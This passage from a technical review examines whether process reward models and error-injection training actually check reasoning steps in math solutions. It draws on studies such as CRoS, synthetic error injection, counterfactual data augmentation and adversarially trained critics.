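| Solution only | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the steps removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half of the steps removed | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Wrong problem | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
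| No reward model, one solution | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

(The last two altered inputs for Skywork 7B show averages recalculated from the four test scores, because the printed averages don't match them.)

Without the problem, the Skywork models kept most of their advantage over a single solution, while the Llama models lost roughly a quarter of theirs. Xu, Dong and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions mainly on coherence, not on whether they follow from the problem.

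The result is weaker evidence about calculation, because a model can check 4 × 12 = 48 without seeing the problem, and a solution that mentions 4 boxes of 12 pencils reveals much of the problem. The experiment also used ordinary model-written solutions. Hiding the problem would be more informative with edits such as 4 × 15 = 60, where the arithmetic is correct but the 12 has been changed to 15.

Showing the models the wrong problem removed all or nearly all of the advantage in three of the four, so those three use the problem when they have one. In a separate measurement with Skywork 1.5B, changing the numbers in the problem moved the scores more than removing the problem did, especially on GSM8K. A careful checker should react this way, since 4 × 12 = 48 no longer answers a problem that now has 7 boxes, but a superficial comparison of numbers could produce the same reaction.

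Removing every step except the final answer generally changed the scores most. This isn't necessarily a flaw either, because there are no steps left to check.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) adds a harmless-edit control. GPT-4o reworded ProcessBench solutions or changed their length without changing the reasoning, and Skywork-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored both versions. Nearly all scores moved by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so these two PRMs evidently don't treat every edit as an error. But the control covered only wording and length, and testing a model trained on altered numbers requires a control in which the numbers are altered but the mathematics is still correct, such as 12 × 4 = 48.

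The same two PRMs differed in how they scored edits that should lower the score. When a solution was paired with the wrong problem, Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8, while Qwen's hardly changed. When GPT-4o inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, Qwen's score fell by the full 1 in many cases and hardly changed in many others. Skywork's penalties were weaker overall.

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that PRMs may mainly detect fluent reasoning. But fluency alone can't explain their results, because the inserted assumptions were presumably fluent too and Qwen still rejected many of them. The difference between Skywork and Qwen may come partly from what they learned to predict. Skywork estimates the chance of success, which is very low when a solution addresses the wrong problem. Qwen is trained to find the first faulty step, and every step in such a solution may be sound in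 itself.

Most of these reward models were trained on solutions written by language models, not on programmed edits. They show what a reward model can learn to rely on, but one trained on edits might rely more on surface clues, because a program leaves the same clues repeatedly. Or it might do more of the calculation, because the original and altered solutions are otherwise almost identical.

Chi and Wang removed one clue by carrying every error forward into later steps. But they trained their PRM on logic, so its low ProcessBench score could be due to the switch to mathematics as much as to a failure to check the steps. No one appears to have run all five tests on a math PRM trained on programmed edits.

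### Changing only the order

Deleting a step removes its numbers, and inserting an error adds a false number. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *CRoS* that a model may react to such edits because the information changed, not because it relies on the reasoning. They keep every step and change only the order. Their method trains models to solve problems, not to grade solutions, so it is only indirectly relevant to PRMs.

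For a response with steps $s$, they calculate

$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\tilde{s}_j) .$$

Here $\ell(s)$ is the average log-probability per token that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the final answer, given the problem and the steps $s$. Each $\tilde{s}_j$ is a shuffled version of the steps, and $M$ is 2. A large $F$ means shuffling makes the answer much less likely. Training rewards correct answers as usual and adds a bonus or penalty that depends on how each correct response's $F$ ranks among those for the same problem.

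For a four-step solution like the pencil one, the shuffle must reverse at least three of the six pairs of steps, which 15 of the 24 possible orders do. This rule excludes the harmless exchange of S1 and S2, which reverses only one pair.

Yu and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on a logic task and a number game, then tested it on 500 problems from five other sets of logic puzzles and games.

| Reward added to the one for correct answers | Accuracy |
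|---|---|
| Sensitivity to order (CRoS) | 46.8% |
| Reasoning sufficient to reach the answer | 43.8% |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 43.0% |
| None | 41.8% |
| Sensitivity to deleted steps (two versions) | 34.2% each |

CRoS's three-point lead over the best alternative amounts to 15 problems, about one standard error if the two scores came from separate sets of problems. CRoS also led at the other four difficulty levels on these puzzles, so the lead is less likely to be due to chance.

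The other rewards had side effects. Models rewarded for sensitivity to deletions wrote about 350 and 316 tokens per response, compared with 1,890 for the model rewarded only for correct answers. The reward for sensitivity to inserted mistakes is higher when a false step changes the final answer, so a model that corrects the mistake gets a lower reward. With this reward, signs of self-correction fell from 18% of responses to 12%.

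To support their argument about information, the researchers inserted, at different points in the reasoning, a sentence that gave away the answer. The score based on deletions ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, the one based on inserted mistakes from 0.36 to 0.54, and CRoS from 0.07 to 0.12. CRoS varied least in absolute terms, but its highest value was 1.7 times its lowest, compared with 1.5 times for the score based on inserted mistakes, so it was not clearly the most stable.

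Shuffling also leaves a clue, because it usually changes which number comes last. Only one of the 15 permitted orders of the pencil solution still ends with S4, and so with 73. A model that simply copies the last number would therefore become less likely to answer 73 after a shuffle, even if it didn't follow the reasoning. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) found that the final answers of three small models matched the last number in their own working 96–97% of the time, and even wrong answers matched it at least 90% of the time. This isn't proof of a shortcut, because one would expect the same result if a model works out the answer and then states it.

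Training with CRoS also made the model more likely to follow misleading hints, with a score of 0.218 compared with 0.139 for the model rewarded only for correct answers. A model can rely more on written reasoning without checking it, and this reliance may even make it less likely to check.

### Learning only what the edits change

Earlier work on text classification offers a precedent. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews with as few changes as possible. A simple classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews got 80.0% right on original reviews but only 51.0% on edited ones. After training on both versions, it got 83.7% right on original reviews and 87.3% on edited ones.

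The original classifier had learned to treat words such as "romantic" and "horror" as signs of a good or bad review. The editors left these words alone, so they appeared under both labels and no longer helped predict the label. Pairs of correct and perturbed solutions work the same way. Maya's name, the pencils and the layout appear in both, so a model can't use them to tell which solution is wrong, and any clue has to come from the edit.

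BERT, an early language model, could tell edited reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This did little harm, because people had edited positive reviews to be negative and negative reviews to be positive, so recognizing an edit didn't reveal the label. Programs that perturb solutions only turn correct solutions into incorrect ones, so a model that recognizes the edit also knows the label. Adding harmless edits labelled correct, or repairing incorrect solutions with equally small edits, would keep edits from revealing the label.

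Kaushik and colleagues also edited sentence pairs used for the task of deciding whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier given only the second sentence had been right 69.0% of the time, because the wording contained clues to the label. When trained only on the edited pairs, it was right 32.4% of the time, no better than always choosing the most common label. In those pairs, the same second sentence appeared with different first sentences and different labels, so its wording no longer helped predict the label.

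The equivalent for math is to edit the problem and keep the solution. If the problem is changed so that each box holds 15 pencils instead of 12, the step 4 × 12 = 48 is wrong for the new problem, although the solution's text hasn't changed. Such pairs would force a model to compare the solution with the problem but wouldn't teach it to multiply.

Edits can also teach a model to ignore things that matter. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show this with a linear model that has several genuine signals of the correct label and some misleading ones. If editors change only one genuine signal, the others stay the same when the label flips, and they look as irrelevant as the misleading ones. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, training on edited data is worse than training on unedited data if

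$$\lVert \mu_{\text{edited}} \rVert^2 < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.77 ,$$

where the left-hand side is the edited signals' share of the total strength of the genuine ones. In the pencil problem, a program that changes only results leaves the operands correct in both versions. Whether the operands match the problem then predicts nothing in the training data, even though it matters in real solutions.

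Joshi and He then held out edit types in the sentence task. They trained a language model on sets of 1,400 examples. Each set was either unedited or built around one type of edit. The table shows accuracy on four types.

| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Changed quantities | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 74.9 | 75.2 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Inserted words | 79.3 | 67.8 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
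| Replaced words | 68.6 | 79.7 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 76.4 | 77.1 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on inserted words improved accuracy on inserted words but lowered it on the other three types of edit. Training on replaced phrases, the broadest type, lowered accuracy the least. On a separate question-answering task, training on replaced words improved accuracy on every edit type tested, but only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edited. Mixing a few edits into ordinary data may therefore be safer than training on edits alone. Joshi and He also found that, with the total number of examples fixed, adding more types of edit improved accuracy on a different dataset.

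Edits can strengthen an existing shortcut. In the sentence task, people often created a contradiction by adding a word such as "not". On test examples where an added negation did not change the answer, the model trained on edited data scored 49.6%, while the model trained on unedited data scored 57.5%. Similarly, if a program always breaks solutions by changing a result, a model trained on them could learn to reject solutions with unusual results and accept all others.

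*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) replaces the fixed list of edits with a second model that learns to write errors the PRM misses. The PRM then trains on those errors, so a surface clue stops working once the second model learns to avoid it. Using the resulting PRM raised problem-solving accuracy by 3.4 percentage points over the strongest other PRM, and by 5.3 points on unfamiliar kinds of task. The larger gain on unfamiliar tasks would be expected if the PRM relied less on clues specific to its training data, but solving accuracy can't show whether it had begun to calculate.

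## Does skill at finding inserted errors carry over to a model's own errors?

A model could catch nearly every inserted error and still miss most of its own, because a program inserts errors without regard to which steps the model finds hard, while the model's own errors fall on the steps it gets wrong. The most direct test is *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, in which Wu, Kapur, Sahai and Russell trained models on inserted errors and then tested them on both inserted errors and the models' own.

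### Training on inserted errors

Wu and colleagues trained three small models (Qwen2.5-Math, Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each) to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. For each task, they trained one version of every model on only correct worked solutions and another on a mix of 80% correct solutions and 20% with one to four errors at random steps.

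Each inserted error was followed by the phrase "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The loss excluded the inserted errors, so the model learned to write only the phrase and the correction.

To design the errors, the researchers looked at the mistakes that Qwen2.5 and an extra model, Gemma-2, made in multiplication. Many were carry errors. To imitate these, the program finds a column that adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry, and changes the 9 to a 10 or the 10 to a 9. In 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252, the leftmost column adds up to 9, and treating it as 10 gives 106,252. The table shows how often the program made each change.

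| Change to the result | Addition steps | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Add or drop a carry | 50% | 0% |
| Replace two neighbouring digits | 20% | 40% |
| Replace one digit with any other | 12.5% | 25% |
| Replace one digit with a nearby one | 12.5% | 25% |
| Add a number between −10 and 10 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Add a number between −100 and 100 | 2.5% | 5% |

In Sudoku, each correct step fills a cell that has only one possible digit left. Half of the inserted errors were illegal moves, and the other half filled a cell that still had several possible digits. When all the inserted errors were illegal moves, the models did not learn to correct errors.

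To test the model on its own errors, Wu and colleagues took solutions from the version trained only on correct ones, cut them off right after the first error, and had the other version continue. The errors therefore came from a closely related model rather than the tested model itself. An error counted as recognized if the tested model wrote the phrase next, and as corrected if the following step was also right.

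| Model and task | Inserted errors recognized | Own errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the best case, Qwen2.5 on multiplication, the share of errors corrected fell from 99% to 40%. Sampling at a higher temperature made little difference to correction. For Qwen2.5, giving the phrase and the correction more weight in training also made little difference.

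Final accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 points. On Sudoku it rose by roughly 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 but not for Gemma-3. With 1,000 test problems, a 10-point gain is well beyond chance, so the paper's title is slightly too pessimistic. But error correction can hardly explain the gain for Qwen2.5, because a model that recognizes 8% of its errors could correct at most 8 puzzles in 100, even if it had failed all of them before. Qwen2.5 probably made fewer errors to begin with.

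### Why coverage was not enough

To check whether the generator had missed the errors that models make themselves, Wu and colleagues collected from each model 100 multiplication solutions containing an error, then generated 10,000 false versions of each incorrect step. The model's exact error appeared at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for Gemma-3 and 96.0% for Llama-3.2.

This is a generous measure. If the generator produces a particular error with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once is

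$$1 - (1-p)^{10{,}000},$$

which already reaches 95% when $p$ is 0.0003. A stricter measure is how often the generator makes the exact error. That probability was above 15% for 70% of Qwen2.5's errors, but for only 30% of Gemma-3's. Qwen2.5 also kept much more of its ability to recognize errors, so frequency may matter as well as coverage, although two models are little to go on. The researchers checked coverage only for multiplication, and the collapse on Sudoku could still be due to missing kinds of error.

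A model that finds inserted errors by checking the arithmetic, not by relying on surface clues, can still miss its own errors because its check can repeat them. Suppose a model always gets 4 × 12 right but forgets the carry in 48 + 45 and gets 83. If a program writes 4 × 12 = 58, the model can recalculate, get 48, and flag the line. If the model itself writes 48 + 45 = 83, it gets 83 again when it recalculates and accepts the line.

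Random placement makes such a check look very good in training. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 solved 92% of the multiplication problems. Each solution has seven steps, so if errors are equally likely at every step, the model gets about 1.2% of steps wrong, and about 1.2% of randomly placed errors would land on those steps. Even if half of those matched the model's own error exactly, only 6 in 1,000 inserted errors would be mistakes the model really makes. The check could miss all of them and still recognize more than 99% of inserted errors.

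Context may also explain why the models flagged errors without fixing them. The false step was the most likely one before the phrase and often remained so afterwards. Wu and colleagues write that a model that flags an error without correcting it almost always repeats it. Their figures for Qwen2.5 on multiplication imply a lower rate. The model flagged 78% of its errors and corrected 40%, so it flagged 38% without fixing them. It repeated the original error in a quarter of all failed corrections, or 15% of cases, which is about two in five of the errors it flagged but didn't fix.

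They suggest that a model may learn one mechanism for calculating a step and another for checking it, without learning to use the check to change the calculation. They did not test this idea.

They also considered whether checking a multiplication step is as hard as doing it. They used Sudoku to try to avoid that difficulty, because a model can check a move against the rules without solving the puzzle. Qwen2.5 still recognized only 8% of its Sudoku errors. However, only illegal moves are that easy to check. To reject a legal move made too early, the model has to find another digit that also fits the cell.

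### What follows for preference and reward training

These models learned by supervised fine-tuning to write a phrase announcing an error and then a correction, so the results don't transfer directly to DPO or process reward models. DPO on perturbed solutions changes which steps a model is likely to write and doesn't teach it to announce errors. But where the errors are placed is a problem there too, because a random edit usually falls on a step the model already gets right.

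Preference training can also target error correction. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), both responses in a pair follow a false step. The chosen response corrects the step, and the rejected one continues as if it were correct.

A process reward model often grades solutions from another model, whose weaknesses may differ from its own. For example, after training on inserted errors, the specialised models of Li and colleagues found some of GPT-3.5's own errors. But if the reward model and the solver come from the same base model, they may make the same mistake in the same place.

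#### Would training on own errors help?

Training a model on its own errors avoids the mismatch with inserted errors, but it may not teach the model to recover from them. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) ran a pilot that trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on verified corrections of their own errors. The models learned to predict the corrections but became no better at recovering when they had to continue from an error. Training on more corrections sometimes lowered their accuracy on other problems.

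Qiu and Agarwal also tested whether untrained Qwen3 models could recognize errors. The models judged 200 pairs of partial solutions. In each pair, one solution stopped before an error and the other included it. Even with a correct worked solution for comparison, the models flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the partial solutions that contained an error. Some answers were unreadable and counted as wrong, which lowers these figures slightly.

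In a separate test, the same models continued from 50 openings that contained errors. They reached a valid solution in 74.5% to 88.5% of attempts when they could see the worked solution, and in 48.5% to 66.0% when they could not. Qwen3 often recovered from errors even though it was poor at flagging them, while the models of Wu and colleagues flagged errors they could not fix. Recovery is weak evidence of checking, because a model can ignore the faulty steps and follow the worked solution.

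Outside mathematics, too, a model can attempt more corrections without succeeding at more of them. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), training on examples of self-correction made Llama-3.1-8B abandon off-topic answers more often, but it did not succeed more often at correcting them.

### A setting where inserted mistakes helped

Inserted mistakes worked much better in *Physics of Language Models* (2024). Ye, Xu and colleagues trained models from scratch on synthetic word problems with program-written solutions. Every quantity in a problem depends on others, and the calculations use only whole numbers from 0 to 22, so the main difficulty is computing the quantities in a workable order.

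The inserted mistake is starting to calculate a quantity too early. In the pencil problem, this would mean writing "the total number of items is" before working out the number of pens. A marker for going back comes next, followed by the correct step.

The table compares training sets. "True mistakes" are always quantities the model cannot compute yet. "Later steps" are quantities from later in the solution, some of which the model could already compute. The percentages are the chance of an insertion before each step. The last column covers problems that need 23 operations, whereas the training problems needed at most 15.

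| Training | Average accuracy over all tests | 23-operation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 91.8 | 78.3 |
| True mistakes, 20% | 96.2 | 88.3 |
| True mistakes, 50% | 97.5 | 94.5 |
| Later steps, 20% | 95.1 | 82.7 |
| Later steps, 50% | 74.6 | 54.7 |
| Correct solutions, then light fine-tuning on true mistakes, 20% | 85.2–92.9 | 59.4–78.3 |
| Correct solutions, then full further training on true mistakes, 20% | 96.9 | 88.6 |

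The models in the first five rows were trained on the same amount of text, so those whose data included mistakes were trained on fewer problems. They still did better, except when half the steps had a later step inserted before them. The rule for choosing later steps can be applied without understanding the solution, which makes it attractive for real data. But it labels some valid steps as mistakes, which probably explains why it hurt performance so much at the higher rate.

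The last two rows suggest one reason Wu and colleagues got a different result. Light fine-tuning, which adds a small number of trainable weights to a frozen model, hardly helped and sometimes hurt. Further training of all the weights worked, but it used as much text as the original training. Wu and colleagues trained for only 10,000 updates of four solutions each.

The two kinds of error also require different corrections. A model that has started on a quantity too early can choose another one, but a model that has written 48 + 45 = 83 has to redo the sum and get a different result. Furthermore, the inserted mistake was the most common kind that Ye and colleagues' models made, and there was no arithmetic to get wrong in other ways.

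Ye and colleagues report final accuracy but don't compare how well the trained models recognized inserted errors with how well they recognized their own. The model trained with true mistakes at a 20% rate went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on hard problems. That would be often enough to produce the 10-point gain, but it doesn't prove that going back caused it.

The model's own errors were also harder to detect in this study. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a model trained only on correct solutions. The classifier predicted with 99% accuracy whether the model could compute a given quantity yet, but it was right only about 60% of the time on quantities the model wrongly started to compute. Letting the model retry whenever the classifier flagged an error raised accuracy on the 23-operation problems only from 78% to 80%.

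One reason is that the mistakes are not random. Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) traced many of them to internal activity that already marked a quantity as ready to compute, or as necessary, when it was not. This fits Wu and colleagues' explanation that a model's own errors look right to it.

### A test on natural errors in other subjects

*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, by Kim, Falet and colleagues, tested one method on both inserted and natural errors. The method labels each step true or false and uses a language model to calculate the joint probability of the labels and the known correct answer. It then flips one label at a time, keeping every flip that raises this probability and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck at a local maximum.

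The natural errors came from reasoning that Qwen3-4B wrote itself. The table shows the share of steps with the right label.

| Subject | Inserted errors | Natural errors | Natural errors, prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (ProntoQA) | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.71 | not tested | not tested |

The method held up well, but this is limited evidence about transfer. It searches for labels without first learning from inserted errors, so it had no learned skill to carry over. It also needs the correct answer, and the reference labels for natural errors came from GPT-4.1 rather than people. About half of the steps in the data with inserted errors were false. Natural reasoning may contain fewer false steps, in which case labelling most steps true would score higher there.

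Kim and colleagues also trained a model to predict the labels without the correct answer, and then reversed each logical statement that it marked as false. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 10 to 12 points when errors had been inserted, but only from 71.2% to 73.0% on the model's own reasoning, where there was less to repair because most answers were already right. Kim and colleagues call their evidence on natural errors preliminary.

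### What theory can guarantee

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, work out how many examples a verifier needs. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set $H$ of possible verifiers, one of which is perfect. It sees $m$ solutions drawn at random from some distribution, each labelled as correct or marked at its first error, and picks any verifier that makes no mistake on them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that verifier will be wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of new solutions if

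$$m \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left( \ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta} \right).$$

A verifier with an error rate above $\epsilon$ makes no mistakes on $m$ examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^m \le e^{-\epsilon m}$. The probability that at least one such verifier makes no mistakes is therefore at most $|H|\,e^{-\epsilon m}$, and setting this bound equal to $\delta$ gives the formula. For a million possible verifiers, an error rate of 5% and 99% confidence, 369 solutions are enough.

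The number is small because the guarantee covers only new solutions from the same distribution as the training examples. If those examples are perturbed solutions, there is no guarantee for a model's own errors. Even a verifier trained on a model's own errors can lose its guarantee in use, because when it rejects a step, the solver tries another one, and the new solution may no longer resemble the training data.

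Balcan and colleagues also define a stronger goal, rejecting every false solution to most problems, whatever its source. This is possible but requires a complete list of accepted solutions for each training problem and a finite set of possible steps. The learner then needs a negative example for each possible step that departs from an accepted solution.

If each step in the pencil problem has one of four operators and three whole numbers from 0 to 99, there are 4 million possible steps, so a four-step solution would need about 16 million negative examples. A program that scrambles digits produces only a tiny fraction of these. The verifier would also reject any correct solution missing from the list, such as one that starts with 12 × 4 = 48.

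If there are too many correct solutions to list, and the learner gets only one random solution per problem, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to $|H|$, the number of possible verifiers, instead of its logarithm. For a million possible verifiers, that factor is a million, compared with about 14 in the first formula.

### Generators that adapt to the verifier

No program can supply every possible error, so another approach is to let the generator adapt, as Juneja and colleagues do with adversarial training. Their generator earns a point when the PRM accepts a false step, earns nothing when the PRM catches it, and loses a point when the step is still correct. Automatic rules decide whether a step is correct by comparing its numbers, wording and operations with a reference solution. The PRM leads its best rival by about 2.3 points in unweighted averages of the listed math scores,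 though the abstract reports 3.4. These scores measure problem solving, not the detection of natural errors.

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested their verifier directly on natural errors. They call it a critic because it writes a short analysis before its verdict. The critic and a generator both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The generator rewrites a correct step, and the new step counts as an error only if another model's success rate falls from at least 75% to zero. Reinforcement learning then rewards the critic for correct verdicts and the generator for errors that the critic accepts as correct.

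The tests used steps that people had labelled in solutions written by models, with equal numbers of correct and false steps. DeltaBench contains long reasoning from models such as DeepSeek-R1.

| Test and measure | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average | 70.8 | 76.8 | 77.7 |
| PRM800K, average | 71.0 | 72.8 | 75.8 |
| PRM800K, errors caught | 74.2 | 86.1 | 76.9 |
| PRM800K, correct steps accepted | 67.8 | 59.4 | 74.8 |
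| DeltaBench, average | 54.9 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| DeltaBench, errors caught | 64.0 | 49.3 | 52.8 |
| DeltaBench, correct steps accepted | 45.9 | 68.4 | 68.2 |

The averages rose on all three tests, which is the best evidence here that training on inserted errors can improve judgement of natural solutions. But on the two tests that list errors separately, most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The share of errors caught rose by only 2.7 points on PRM800K and fell by 11.2 points on DeltaBench.

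The critic also learned from more than inserted errors. Before the first round, it had trained on about 21,800 analyses of human-labelled steps from PRM800K, and the generator had learned to imitate errors from the same dataset.

Most of the gain on ProcessBench did not depend on adapting the generator. Round 1 produced 6.0 of the 6.9 points, using errors from the initial generator, which had not yet learned from the critic's verdicts. The adapted generator supplied new errors only in round 2.

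Adapting the generator could even make the critic worse. When Chen and colleagues paired the adapted generator with the improved critic, the generator fooled it only 13.2% of the time, and training on the resulting data lowered the ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. Against the original critic, the adapted generator succeeded 32.5% of the time, and training on those data produced the final score of 77.7%. The researchers suspect that the critic learns little new from a one-sided contest. They did not run a second round with fresh errors from the initial generator, so their results don't show how much the adaptation itself contributed.
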